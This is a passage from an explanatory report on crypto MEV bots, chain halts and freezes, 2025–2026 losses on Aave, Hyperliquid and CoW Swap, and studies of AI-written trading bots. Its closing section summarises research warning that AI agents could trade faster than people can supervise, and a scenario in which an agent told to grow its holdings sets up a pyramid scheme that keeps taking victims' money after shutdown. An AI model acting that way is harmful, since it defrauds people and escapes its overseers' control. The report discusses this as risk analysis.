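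Everstake replied that it used "filtering mechanisms specifically to prevent this type of activity" and did not encourage front-running or sandwiching. Blockspace noted that other large companies on Solana ran MEV systems with different designs. Protos reported that the four firms had not responded.

If Vacariu traced the payments correctly, they show that somebody paid for data, but not that buyers used it for sandwiches. Heimbach and colleagues concluded that leaks by particular leaders were unlikely to explain most of the recent sandwiches, but their data ended in June 2026, before some of the alleged payments began in July. If the allegations are true, Solana has a market in early access to transaction data that no one company can close, and users can't tell which leaders take part.

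Some projects are also trying to make the competition more open. EconoTimes' *Solana’s GBX Launches Mainnet Auctions With Two Competing Builders* (2026) describes a service in which builders bid to order transactions during a validator's turn, much as they do on Ethereum. By its own count, the service reached validators with about 5% of Solana's stake in November 2026.

### Halts and freezes

Operators have used their emergency powers mostly against thieves, and these cases give an idea of how quickly they can act.

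| Case | Who decided, and how many had to agree | How long it took | What else stopped | What was already out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Chain, October 2022 | The core team, which had to persuade enough of 26 active validators | A few hours to halt, then about 8 hours offline | Everything | About $100 million of $570 million |
| Linea, June 2024 | The company running the sequencer, alone | Offline for about an hour | Everything | Much of about $6.8 million |
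| Sui, May 2025 | Validators with more than a third of the stake | A few hours | Nothing else on the chain | About $60 million of $220 million |
| Arbitrum, April 2026 | 9 of the 12 members of its Security Council | Two days | Nothing | Most of $292 million |
| Cosmos Hub, September 2026 | Validators with more than a third of the stake | Offline for over 24 hours | Everything | About $2 million of $9.5 million |
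| Arbitrum, October 2026 | 9 of the 12 members of its Security Council | About a day | Nothing | Nearly all of $6.3 billion |

BNB Chain was halted after an attacker exploited a bridge, a system for moving assets between chains, to create two million new coins. Linea's operator halted its chain after a thief emptied the exchange Velocore, and blocked the thief's addresses. Both halts were crude because no user could make a transaction until the chain restarted.

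A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators with more than two thirds of the stake, so validators with a little over a third can block it by refusing. After a thief robbed the exchange Cetus, validators refused all transactions from the thief's addresses but kept processing others. They later approved a software change that recovered the frozen money without the thief's key.

Arbitrum's Security Council, a committee that token holders elect, can change the chain's contracts in an emergency. On 18 April 2026, an attacker stole about $292 million in tokens from the project KelpDAO. CryptoPotato's *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that two days later the council moved 30,766 ETH out of the attacker's reach without disturbing other users.

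In October 2026 the council did this again after the largest cryptocurrency theft in history, from the exchange Binance. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that the council temporarily changed the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, allowing transactions to be sent from the thief's address without a signature. Basis Desk uses AI to write its articles, so the technical details may be unreliable, but other outlets give matching amounts. Brooks's *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026) values the recovered assets at $30 million. Releasing them to Binance required a vote of token holders, which reached its quorum in December, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

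That $30 million was less than half a percent of what Binance lost. *Hackers steal $6.3bn from Binance in record heist blamed on North Korea* (2026) reports that most of the theft took about 20 minutes, and that Tether, Circle and other companies quickly froze about half of the stolen assets. These companies issue tokens worth a dollar each and can block any address from moving them, on every chain where the tokens are issued. They could also freeze a searcher bot's dollar tokens, though its owner could avoid this by holding ether.

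The two Cosmos cases show how broad a halt can be. An attacker took over two applications on the chain Neutron, and some of the stolen money reached the Cosmos Hub, a larger connected chain. Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* reports that the Hub's validators stopped the whole chain to secure about $2.2 million. A month earlier, MANTRA, which used related software, stopped all transfers and staking after an incident that affected two wallets, according to CryptoPotato's *MANTRA Freezes Blockchain After Cosmos EVM Incident as Token Hits New Low*.

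None of these actions would have been fast enough to stop a searcher bot's trade. A freeze can work against thieves because they often leave stolen money in one place for hours or days, while an arbitrage is over within a block. To stop bots from trading, an operator would have to run a filter all the time or keep the chain closed.

### Who can pause, filter or reorder

| Chain | Pause the chain | Filter transactions | Reorder transactions |
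|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | No single party | Each builder, in its own blocks | Each builder, in its own blocks |
| Base | The sequencer's operator | The sequencer's operator | The sequencer's operator |
| Arbitrum | The sequencer's operator | The sequencer's operator | The sequencer's operator, which sells a 200-millisecond head start |
| Linea | The sequencer's operator | The sequencer's operator | The sequencer's operator |
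| Solana | Validators with more than a third of the stake | Each leader, during its turn | Each leader, during its turn |
| Sui | Validators with more than a third of the stake | Validators with more than a third of the stake | Validators jointly |
| BNB Chain | Enough validators, in practice at the core team's request | Whoever builds the block | Whoever builds the block |
| Cosmos Hub | Validators with more than a third of the stake | Each validator, in its own blocks | Each validator, in its own blocks |

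EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (2026) cites Fidelity researchers who found that about 20 validators held more than a third of Solana's stake in the third quarter of 2026. These validators could probably agree to halt the chain in an emergency, as BNB Chain's validators did. They would find it much harder to keep refusing bots every day, as would Ethereum's builders.

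Halting a chain can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. While the Cosmos Hub was offline, nobody could send a payment on it. Someone with a loan on a halted chain can't add collateral or repay, even as prices elsewhere keep moving. When the chain restarts, its oracles may report a whole day's fall at once, as MakerDAO's did on a smaller scale in March 2020, and bots can immediately liquidate loans that no longer have enough collateral.

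A filter avoids this, but users must trust whoever controls it. Traders on Base can't check whether the sequencer's operator uses its view of the queue, and anyone with money on Arbitrum depends on nine council members not to move it without good reason. An attacker can also gain this kind of power. Protos reports that Neutron's attacker did so by winning a vote of token holders, and that the tokens needed to pass it cost $20,199.

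## 2025–2026: losses that no one could pause

Arbitrum's council could recover some stolen money in 2026 because the thieves had left it in place for a day or more. Several other losses in 2025 and 2026 took minutes or less. In most of these cases the bots did what their owners intended, but acted on a mistaken price or order.

### 10 October 2025: $19 billion of forced sales

On 10 October 2025 the United States unexpectedly announced 100% tariffs on Chinese imports. Within a few hours, crypto exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, puts this at roughly ten times any earlier episode.

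The exchanges' own programs carried out these liquidations, not searcher bots. The positions were perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. A trader puts up a deposit and can hold a position many times larger. When losses have used up most of the deposit, the exchange's program closes the position. A bot that liquidates loans on Aave or Compound can skip an unprofitable liquidation, but an exchange's program sells at whatever price it can get. The $19 billion therefore doesn't measure how the independent liquidation bots performed that day.

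Hyperliquid, one of these exchanges, keeps its records on a public blockchain, so outsiders can count every forced sale. Garcia Seuma's preprint on the engine of the cascade dates the start of the crash to 20:50 UTC. Over the next 15.7 hours, Hyperliquid's engine sold $733 million of positions on the open market, $644 million of it in the first half hour. The exchange's backstop, a vault that takes over failing positions directly, absorbed 62.6% of all forced sales by value, which implies a total of nearly $2 billion. In the worst minute, 21:19, the engine closed $641 million of positions, and only $64 million of that reached the market.

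These records allow a direct estimate of the cascade's branching ratio. In the first half hour, $1 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.0033%, and a 1% fall in price forced about $58.7 million of further sales. So $1 million of sales led to about

0.0033 × $58.7 million ≈ $195,000

of further sales, a ratio of 0.195. Garcia Seuma's other main estimate compares the $644 million with the $733 million and arrives at 0.12. It is probably too low, because it treats everything in the first half hour as the original shock, although some of those sales must have been reactions to earlier ones.

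By either estimate, most of the damage on Hyperliquid came from the initial shock, though neither estimate includes feedback through other exchanges. Garcia Seuma expects exchanges without a backstop vault to show stronger chain reactions. Nobody has tested this, since few exchanges publish the necessary records. Binance, which does not publish them, paid customers $283 million in compensation after the crash.

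An operator who could see a crash coming could pause in advance. Systems close to a tipping point often recover more slowly from small disturbances, so each reading resembles the previous one more than usual. Garcia Seuma looked for this sign before seven crashes, testing 39 combinations of settings on each kind of data. Before the October 2025 crash, it appeared in order flow (the balance between aggressive buying and selling) under 29 of the 39 combinations, but in prices under only 4. Before the August 2024 crash, it appeared in prices under 28 and in order flow under only 1, so an alarm designed around either crash would have missed the other.

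The balance between aggressive buyers and sellers fluctuated less than usual before all six crashes for which he had data. No other pattern preceded all six, and in two cases the change was within the range of ordinary weeks. An operator would therefore have had to pause the engine after the crash had begun, with about half an hour to do it.

### 10 March 2026: a wrong price on Aave

Five months later, lending bots liquidated 34 accounts on Aave that should have been safe. The borrowers' collateral was wstETH, a token that represents staked ether and slowly gains value as staking rewards build up. One wstETH was worth about 1.229 staked ether that day.

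Aave limits the exchange rate it will accept for this token. Without a limit, someone who briefly pushed up the reported rate could borrow more than the collateral was worth. The limit is

cap = recorded rate + permitted growth since the recorded date.

Chaos Labs, which managed risk settings for Aave, had just deployed an automated agent to keep the record up to date. According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) on Aave's governance forum, the recorded rate was 1.1572, and the agent was meant to replace it with 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier. But Aave's contract allows the recorded rate to rise by at most 3% every three days, so the agent could raise it only to 1.1919, though it still set the date to seven days earlier. With one week's growth added to 1.1919, the cap came to about 1.1939, 2.85% below the true rate at the time.

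Aave now valued every wstETH at the cap, and loans with a health factor below about 1.03 could be liquidated. Many borrowers used a setting called E-Mode, which permits larger loans when the prices of the collateral and the debt normally move together. Their loans were fairly safe against ordinary market moves but vulnerable to a false price.

Bots took 10,938 wstETH, worth about $26 million. They gained from the bonus and also from the price error, which was worth about

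10,938 × 1.229 × 2.855% ≈ 384 ETH.

This is close to the 382.76 ETH in TokenLogic (2026), in *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, a compensation proposal to Aave's token holders:

| | ETH |
|---|---|
| Borrowers' loss from the wrong price | 382.76 |
| Borrowers' loss from liquidation bonuses and fees | 129.72 |
| Recovered from a block builder | 141.60 |
| Liquidation fees that Aave had collected | 13.32 |
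| Returned by one searcher after negotiation | 41.62 |
| Left for Aave's treasury, including 1 ETH of goodwill | 316.94 |

The error made liquidation about four times as profitable as it would have been with the bonus alone. A bot that compared Aave's price with the market price would have had more reason to liquidate, because the collateral was priced below market. Borrowers bore the loss rather than lenders, and Aave had no bad debt.

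### Who could have stopped the update

According to Rekt's *Aave*, the update went from the agent to Aave in one block without manual review. The liquidations followed immediately. LlamaRisk, another risk firm that works for Aave, noticed them within minutes and alerted the others. It said in the same forum discussion that it could not see the agent's code and had no power to approve or block an update.

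Chaos Labs cut the wstETH borrowing limit to one token on each of the two affected markets. This restricted new loans but did not stop liquidations. The error ended when people with authority over the settings manually corrected the recorded rate. Four days later, ACI and Chaos Labs (2026), in *[Direct to AIP] Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime*, proposed restoring the old borrowing limits of 180,000 and 70,000 wstETH.

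The two risk firms disagreed about the cause. Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for operating the oracle but called the failure a narrow edge case. The recorded rate had gone more than a year without an update, so the agent had to raise it by 6.1% at once. Normally wstETH gains 0.06–0.08% in a week, far below the 3% limit. LlamaRisk answered that the limit was a known, fixed feature of the contract. Testing the update on a copy of the chain, or comparing the new cap with the current rate, would have exposed the error.

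LlamaRisk has the better argument, because this was the agent's first update and a year-old record is to be expected when an agent is new. The firm also had an interest in making that argument, since it was asking for a role in approving future updates. It pointed to another automated system that was supposed to raise interest rates when demand for loans surged. During a surge in February 2026, that system instead cut a key rate setting and kept it below its stated minimum for more than 125 hours.

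Forum users suggested a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations after an abnormal fall in the accepted rate. Chaos Labs objected that the cap sometimes has to sit below the reported rate to reject a manipulated price. A breaker that reacted to any gap between the two could let an attacker switch off liquidations. It could instead react to a sudden fall in the cap itself, which no manipulation of the market rate would produce. Chaos Labs said it was discussing safeguards with Aave's developers and adding a check that compares each proposed cap with the current rate.

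### Auctions that return liquidation profits

When an oracle update opens a loan to liquidation, the first bot to act on it profits. Bots normally bid to be first, and their bids go to the builder and the proposer. In the 2020 section's example of a $3,750 liquidation bonus, a bot that bid 90% of the bonus would pay them $3,375, and the lending protocol would get none of it.

An oracle-value auction redirects this payment. The oracle provider sends its price update through a private channel, and searchers bid for the right to liquidate immediately after it. A builder places the winning liquidation right after the update in the block. Most of the winning bid goes to the lending protocol, which can use it to compensate borrowers or build a reserve, and the oracle provider usually keeps a share.

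Aave's 141.6 ETH came from a related arrangement, in which a builder refunded part of what bots had paid for positions that depended on the oracle update. Chaos Labs attributed the refund to BuilderNet, while TokenLogic attributed it to Titan, BuilderNet's largest competitor. The amounts match, so both firms are evidently describing the same payment.

Chaos Labs wrote that the bonus value had been "substantially recaptured". The refund was larger than the roughly 116 ETH of bonuses that liquidators received, but it covered 28% of their total gain of about 499 ETH, which includes the gain from the price error. The searcher's voluntary return raised the recovery to 37%. This was one unusual event, and a liquidation at a correct price would probably have a different recovery rate.

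The arrangement also makes a lending protocol more dependent on its oracle provider. The provider already determines which loans fail, and in a full auction it also controls who receives the update first. If the auction stalls during a crash, liquidations are delayed while collateral loses value. A provider can reduce this risk by publishing the update to everyone after a short delay, but collateral can still lose value during that delay when prices are moving fast.

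A provider that keeps part of the proceeds also earns more when more people are liquidated. Nothing suggests that this influenced anyone in March. But an auction has no way to distinguish a correct update from a faulty one, and bots will bid more for the faulty one if it undervalues collateral.

### 12 March 2026: $50 million for $36,000

Two days after the price error, someone used Aave's website to exchange $50.4 million of deposited USDT, a dollar token, for Aave's own token, AAVE. The user received about 327 AAVE, worth around $36,000.

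The website passed the order to CoW Swap, a trading service where programs called solvers compete to offer the best execution. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026) compares the two companies' accounts of what went wrong. Three solvers gave quotes. The best would have returned $5–6 million of AAVE, already a loss of about 90%, but CoW Swap's checking system rejected the better quotes because of an outdated gas limit. The only quote that passed offered about 329 AAVE, and the system used it to set the lowest amount the user would accept.

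The order still might have gone better. One solver found a more favourable route and won two auctions in a row, but it submitted neither transaction and then stopped bidding. A weaker solver won the order and sent the money through a SushiSwap pool that held only about $73,000.

If half of that pool was ether and half was AAVE, each side held about $36,500. Ignoring fees and any loss in the earlier step from USDT to ether, the formula x·y = k gives

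36,500 × 50,000,000 / (36,500 + 50,000,000) ≈ $36,470

of AAVE. A trade of $1 million would have bought about $35,200 worth, so the other $49 million bought roughly $1,300 more. It also left the pool with almost $50 million of ether and hardly any AAVE. The next trader could get nearly all of that ether by selling the pool about $36,500 of AAVE.

Arbitrage bots competed for that position and gave most of the profit to Titan. *How Three Infrastructure Failures Turned a $50M Collateral Swap into $36K* (Antoine, 2026) reports that one bot took $36.9 million in the same block as the swap. Titan kept $33.6 million and paid $1.2 million to the validator, which belonged to the staking service Lido. If both amounts came from this bot's takings, the bot kept about $2.1 million, or 6%. The Block reports that another bot made roughly $9.9 million. DL News' *A crypto user accidentally swapped $50m for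 $37,000* gives similar totals of at least $35 million for Titan before it paid the validator and about $13 million for all the bots together.

The bots' payment to Titan included a priority fee of about $34 million, the largest that Rosenmayr and Samadi found for atomic arbitrage since the start of 2024. Titan passed on less than 4% of what it received to the validator, which suggests that no rival builder had a block of comparable value. Otherwise, Titan would have had to bid much more.

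News reports described the $9.9 million trade as a sandwich attack, but CoW Swap's account mentions only trades that followed the swap. The difference has little bearing on the size of the user's loss, because the user received almost exactly the amount in the quote they had accepted. The bots mainly collected money that the user had already given up by placing the order.

CoW Swap also found signs that the transaction had leaked from a private channel into the public mempool. This probably helped the bots prepare, but keeping the order secret would not have fixed its price. Even without a leak, anyone could have traded against the unbalanced pool in the next block.

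The website had warned of a 99.9% price impact, and the user had ticked a box accepting that they could lose the full amount. Aave offered to return its $110,368 fee. The solver that carried out the trade earned less than $1,000. Nikita Ovchinnik, who runs another CoW Swap solver, told DL News that a website handling such an order should guide the user to a suitable way of trading rather than show a checkbox.

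Aave then introduced Aave Shield, which blocks swaps with a price impact above 25% unless the user disables it in the settings. It would have blocked this order even at the best of the rejected quotes. CoW Swap fixed the gas limit and acknowledged that its auction could not detect a solver that repeatedly wins and fails to deliver.

### April 2026: a lending crisis without a liquidation cascade

Aave's largest lending crisis of the spring followed the KelpDAO theft of 18 April. The attacker deposited the stolen rsETH, a token that represents staked ether much as wstETH does, on Aave and borrowed ether against it. Value The Markets' *Aave Reports on rsETH Exploit Fallout and Potential Bad Debt Risks* puts the loans at about 82,650 ETH and 821 wstETH. They were worth around $190 million at that week's prices.

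Liquidation bots could do little about these loans. The health factors were between 1.01 and 1.03, so the contract treated the loans as safe as long as its oracle valued rsETH at full price. A lower oracle price would have let bots liquidate the loans, but a bot also has to sell the collateral it takes, and few buyers would pay full price for tokens whose backing was in doubt.

Aave froze rsETH the same day and reduced the amount people could borrow against it to zero. It then froze ether lending on several chains. These steps limited new borrowing but couldn't undo the loans the attacker already had. *The Aftermath of KelpDAO's Exploit and Its Impact on Aave and Ethereum* (Miller, 2026) reports that depositors withdrew more than $8.45 billion and that there was bad debt bots could not liquidate.

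The sums were much larger than in the March price error, but this was a run by depositors rather than a chain of forced sales. In one respect it was more like MakerDAO's trouble in 2020, because liquidation protects lenders only as long as bots will buy the collateral.

### June 2026: someone robs the sandwich bot

The sandwich bot jaredfromsubway had traded against Ethereum users since early 2023. For years it paid 70–85% of all priority fees from sandwich trades, according to Rosenmayr and Samadi. By spring 2026 it faced a strong competitor, the bot whose address begins 0x01FD, and the fees it paid per dollar traded had roughly tripled in four weeks. It would also commit large sums to tiny opportunities. In May it used more than $1.14 million of ether to trade ahead of a swap worth a few dollars by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

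On 20 June an attacker lured the jaredfromsubway bot with fake trading opportunities and gained access to its funds. At 18:49 UTC the attacker took 1,474.58 ETH and about $4.9 million in dollar tokens in a single transaction. The security firm Blockaid valued the loss at about $7.5 million in *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, and The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) reports that others gave the same estimate.

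Rosenmayr and Samadi instead put the loss at over $15 million, without citing a source. An X account using the bot's name had claimed a $15 million loss and offered a $1 million bounty. But the account had changed its name eight times and promoted unrelated tokens, and several analysts considered it an impersonator. The separate amounts in CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* add up to about $7.5 million, so the lower figure is much better supported.

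The attacker had prepared for weeks, but CertiK's block numbers show that the bot's money was exposed only in the last 268 blocks, or about 54 minutes. The bot had first taken the bait about 21 hours before the theft (6,271 blocks), but that trade was harmless and made it a small profit.

Only the bot's owner could have stopped the theft by acting on the bot itself. Once the attacker had permission to move some of the bot's tokens, switching off its computer would not have been enough, because a contract can use such a permission while the bot is offline. The owner would have had to cancel the permissions or move the tokens elsewhere.

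The attacker exchanged the dollar tokens for ether, putting the money out of reach of the companies that could have frozen the tokens. According to CertiK, the attacker then sent 3,000 ETH to Tornado Cash and converted 1,422 ETH into Dai.

The theft did not give anyone control over sandwich trading. Rosenmayr and Samadi's data end before the theft, but they show that sandwich bots ranked below the leader often replaced one another quickly. The 0x01FD bot was already paying about 20% of the fees in that market, so it was well placed to take over some of the trades.

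### Which losses a pause could have reduced

For most of these losses, the last useful moment to intervene came before the bots made their money:

| Event | Last useful moment | Who could have acted | Most that intervention could have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced sales on Hyperliquid | Before the worst minute, 29 minutes into the crash | The exchange | About a third of forced sales, with a risk of larger losses later |
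| Aave's price error | Before the update took effect | Chaos Labs or a required reviewer | About 512 ETH |
| The $50 million swap | Before a solver executed the order | Aave's website or CoW Swap | Nearly $50 million |
| Loans against stolen rsETH | Before the attacker borrowed | Aave | About $190 million |
| The theft from jaredfromsubway | During the last 54 minutes | The bot's owner | About $7.5 million |

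On Hyperliquid, 88% of the forced sales that reached the market happened in the first half hour, so a pause after that would have come too late for them. Pausing after 25 minutes would have preceded the worst minute, when the engine closed about a third of the positions it closed during the crash. But as with a paused lending contract, a pause could have increased losses if the price had kept falling elsewhere.

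Pausing Aave after LlamaRisk raised the alarm might have saved some borrowers. How many depends on how quickly the bots liquidated the 34 accounts, and Chaos Labs' write-up doesn't give the times of the individual liquidations. The pause would also have had to get into a block before the bots' transactions.

Pausing after the $50 million swap executed would have been useless because the arbitrage took place in the same block. Before the swap executed, the order had gone through two failed auctions, so CoW Swap had at least two chances to stop it without affecting any other trade.

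A mandatory delay before the wstETH update would have done almost no harm. The token gains less than a tenth of a percent in a week, so the old cap could have stayed in force for another day while somebody checked the new one. Updates to ordinary market prices can't safely be delayed that long, as MakerDAO's late oracle update showed in March 2020.

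## 2025–2026: bots written with AI, and the comparison with AI agents

The bots that profited from these losses followed fixed rules, and nobody has shown that an AI model chose any of their trades. Searchers use AI mainly to write bots. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write and test code that searchers used to write by hand.

### AI agents that write bots

*EVAGE* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents (language models that carry out a task over many steps) produce MEV bots. Each bot has a collector that finds possible trades, a planner that works out the amounts, and a validator that tests the plan on a copy of the chain as it stood at a past block. One agent works on each part, and a fourth coordinates them. If a trade fails or loses money, the coordinator sends the error back to the agent whose part caused it. The process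 repeats until the bot makes a profit on at least one past case.

The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, adapted six strategies from Ethereum to BNB Chain. The slowest adaptation took 2.4 hours, and the model's fees stayed under $60. One of the later strategies took much less work because the agents could reuse code from an earlier one. Dividing the work among the agents also helped. On the same 10,000 blocks, the team's bots made 31.17 BNB in simulation, compared with 3.81 BNB for bots written by a single agent, which had overlooked some kinds of trade.

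These profits are upper limits. The tests assumed unlimited capital, no competing bots and no payments to builders, who in practice take most of the revenue from contested trades.

The paper's main example is also less impressive than it looks. In one past block, a user sold 369 ETH to a Uniswap pool, which lowered the price of ether there. A simple bot would have spent $238,026 on ether and made 9.80 ETH. The agents' improved version, which searches for the best trade size, would have spent $1,904,211 and made 71.32 ETH.

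Both results value ether at that day's rate of about $2,876, but the pool's price just before the user's sale works out to about $2,596. At that price, the simple bot makes about 0.86 ETH and the improved one loses about 0.25 ETH, because it keeps buying until ether costs more than before the sale. Most of the reported gain therefore seems to come from valuing a near-instant trade at a daily price.

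### More arbitrage addresses, fewer sandwich addresses

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a single-author preprint from November 2026, looks for the effects of AI coding tools in the market itself. Wu, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, identified 5.04 million arbitrage, sandwich and liquidation transactions from 8,516 addresses on Ethereum between September 2024 and October 2026.

| | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
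|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active arbitrage addresses | 914 | 928 | 1,073 | 3,749 |
| Active sandwich addresses | 207 | 122 | 126 | 133 |
| Active liquidation addresses | 98 | 242 | 105 | 134 |
| Share of arbitrages by the 50 busiest addresses | 80% | 77% | 74% | 50% |

Wu argues that making code easier to write lets more people into arbitrage and liquidation, because any program can read pool prices and loan balances. A sandwich bot also needs early access to users' orders and a builder that will place its trades around them, and coding tools don't provide either.

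The growth in arbitrage fits this explanation, but the fall in sandwich addresses fits it less well. Nearly all of that fall happened by the first quarter of 2025, well before the rapid growth in arbitrage, so the two changes probably had different causes. The number of liquidation addresses depends heavily on how far prices fall that quarter. It reached 327 in the second quarter of 2026 and fell to 134 in the next, so the overall rise of a third means little.

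One owner can also trade from many addresses. If owners had replaced their addresses more often, the quarterly count would have grown without any new competitors. Wu answers that the number of arbitrage addresses active on an average day also rose, from 216 to 711. This makes frequent replacement a less likely explanation, but an owner who runs ten addresses at once would still be counted ten times. New exchange pools could also have attracted more bots.

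Wu stresses that trading stayed concentrated, since the busiest tenth of arbitrage addresses still made 83% of the trades in the last full quarter. But that tenth grew from 91 addresses at the start to 375 at the end, so arbitrage became considerably less concentrated if addresses are even a rough guide to owners.

### What happens when AI services fail

Wu's more direct test uses a registry of 5,868 service failures at 30 providers of AI and related services since January 2025. If owners rely on AI to write code, they should release fewer new trading contracts while it is unavailable. If the bots also use AI while trading, they should trade less then too.

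The main estimate covers failures at Anthropic and OpenAI that lasted between one hour and a day. It relates the number of addresses that released a new trading contract each day to the hours of outage on that day and the three days before, allowing for the day of the week and the month. The model assumes that each hour has the same proportional effect, so

ratio to normal after 8 hours = exp(8 × β),

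where β is the effect of one hour. Wu's result for the day of an eight-hour outage is 0.67, which gives β ≈ −0.05, or about 5% fewer addresses for each hour.

The ratio was 0.82 after one day, 0.66 after two and 1.23 after three. Wu interprets the rebound on the third day as unfinished work that owners released once the service was back. But it makes up for only about a quarter of the earlier shortfall, and the margin of error is wide enough that there may not have been a rebound.

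The fall seems to be specific to trading code. The number of these owners releasing contracts of any kind barely changed (0.94), and the main result was 0.66 after allowing for simultaneous failures at cloud companies. The numbers are small, though. Wu found 2,709 new contracts of this type in about 650 days, or roughly four a day, so losing a third of a day's contracts means one or two fewer.

Wu's best-known figure for live trading, 0.99 of normal, comes from a different model, which compares individual hours and covers outages at 17 AI companies. The fairest comparison uses this hourly model for both new contracts and trading. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

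| Ratio to normal during outage hours | All 17 companies | OpenAI only |
|---|---|---|
| New trading contracts, Ethereum | 0.96 (0.67–1.38) | 0.68 (0.48–0.94) |
| Arbitrage transactions, Ethereum | 0.99 (0.96–1.02) | 1.02 (0.98–1.06) |
| New contracts by bot operators, Base | 0.94 (0.82–1.09) | 0.76 (0.59–0.99) |
| Arbitrage transactions, Base | 1.00 (0.97–1.02) | 0.95 (0.91–0.99) |

The evidence that bots keep trading is strong, because the ranges for arbitrage are narrow and close to 1. The one exception is a 5% fall on Base during OpenAI outages, which Wu's text doesn't discuss. The evidence that owners stop releasing code is weaker, because the drop is clear for OpenAI but not for all companies combined. Including outages at little-used companies would dilute any effect, but Anthropic, whose coding tools are popular, accounts for almost as many outage hours as OpenAI. Wu also tested many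 combinations of outcomes, companies and delays, so some would probably have stood out by chance.

The study can't directly detect AI use, because a blockchain doesn't record which tools a bot's owner used or whether the owner switched to another company's model during an outage. The study also misses some bot updates, because an owner can change a bot's settings off the chain or replace the code behind an existing address without creating a new contract. The supplementary data list 4.9 million arbitrage transactions, about twice the number in the main table for the same period, with no explanation for the difference.

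### The missing liquidations

Liquidations fell to about a quarter of the normal rate during outages. In Wu's main sample of 156 outages, the tracked liquidators made 329 liquidations, compared with 1,303 expected from the same hours on nearby days. It looks as though liquidation bots need AI to run.

However, liquidations come in bursts when prices fall, so a single crash on a comparison day can make several quiet outages look unusual. Adding outages up to October 2026 raised the ratio to 0.51, with a range of 0.18 to 1.51. If the outages had stopped the bots, liquidations should have dropped when an outage began and recovered when it ended. Wu could compare every stage with nearby days for 29 outages. Liquidations were already at 0.21 times their normal level in the hour before the outage and rose to 0.75 during it.

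Some of the shortfall is harder to explain. Wu also compared each outage with the same hours one day earlier and found about half as many liquidations during the outages, though this difference too was within the margin of error. Wu calls the question unresolved and suggests using oracle prices to count how many loans the bots could have liquidated.

Stable prices are the likelier explanation, because waiting for a model's answer would put a liquidation bot at as much of a disadvantage as an arbitrage bot, and arbitrage hardly changed.

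### Why the model stays out of the trading loop

A call to a language model over the internet typically takes several seconds. Base produces a block every two seconds, so the price in the prompt would be out of date by the time the response arrived.

Ethereum produces a block every twelve seconds, so a bot could get a model's answer in time to trade, but it would still usually lose to a faster rival. Suppose a bot spends three seconds querying a model about the $610 price gap between pools A and B. A rival without a model can plan its trade in milliseconds, so it can wait until just before the builder's deadline and account for anything that changed in those three seconds. If another trade has narrowed the gap to $300, the rival adjusts its order and its bid, while the slower bot submits a trade of the wrong size.

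Wu writes that a model call "cannot sit inside that execution cycle", which is slightly too strong for Ethereum, where a slow bot could still win a trade that no faster bot wanted. But for contested trades, owners do better to use a model beforehand. Wen and colleagues did this, and their finished sandwich bots for Ethereum usually planned a trade in under a quarter of a second without calling a model.

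Several things could bring models into live trading:

- A small model on the owner's own computer might answer within milliseconds, at least for simple decisions.
- Some opportunities last long enough for a slow model. In 2020 the tokens that Robinson tried to rescue had sat unprotected for eight hours, and a model that could read unfamiliar contracts might have found them.
- An exchange could collect orders over a longer period and settle them together, which would make a few seconds' delay less costly.

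Models may also already be doing slower work, such as adjusting a bot's settings every few minutes. During a model outage, the bot would keep using its last settings, and Wu's transaction count would probably not change.

### What an AI company could stop

Wu's study implies that cutting off AI services slows the arrival of new searcher bots but doesn't stop the ones already running. An AI company could refuse to help write bots, but owners could turn to a competitor, use an open-weight model (one they can download and run), or write the code by hand as they did before 2023.

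A longer cut-off might have a larger effect. Bots need maintenance as exchanges change their contracts and new pools open, so an owner who depended completely on AI would gradually lose trades to owners who didn't. Wu's data can't show how quickly, because the estimates cover outages of no more than a day.

### What researchers say about AI agents

Papers on the risks of AI agents seldom discuss searcher bots in detail. The clearest comparison is a brief one in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), a theoretical study of programs that learn to pay each other during auctions and other games. It cites MEV, in which bots pay for the position of their transactions, as an existing example of payments by autonomous programs, "already widespread and largely unregulated". This supports the idea that software can run a market of its own, but the paper doesn't examine whether anyone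 could stop such a market.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect AI agents to trade with each other faster than people can supervise. Using the stock market as their example, they warn of something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden market collapse. They cite Hammond and colleagues (2025), among others, on the crash and the broader dangers of interacting agents.

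Tomašev and colleagues are mainly concerned with how easily trouble among agents could spread to the human economy, which they call permeability. No single party controls it, because it results from many people's decisions, so reducing it would take coordination. They suggest, among other things, a separate currency for agents. The searcher market suggests that this would give little protection if people could freely exchange the currency. Crypto tokens are also separate from dollars, but CEX-DEX bots carry price changes from one market to the other. Tomašev and colleagues accept that such exchanges would need controls.

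Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that AI agents with cryptocurrency would be unusually hard to stop. Juels also co-wrote *Flash Boys 2.0*, but the 2025 paper mentions it only in a list of ways an agent could do harm. In the paper's main scenario, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme. Nobody can delete the scheme's contract or easily trace it to the agent, and the contract can keep taking victims' money after the agent is shut down.

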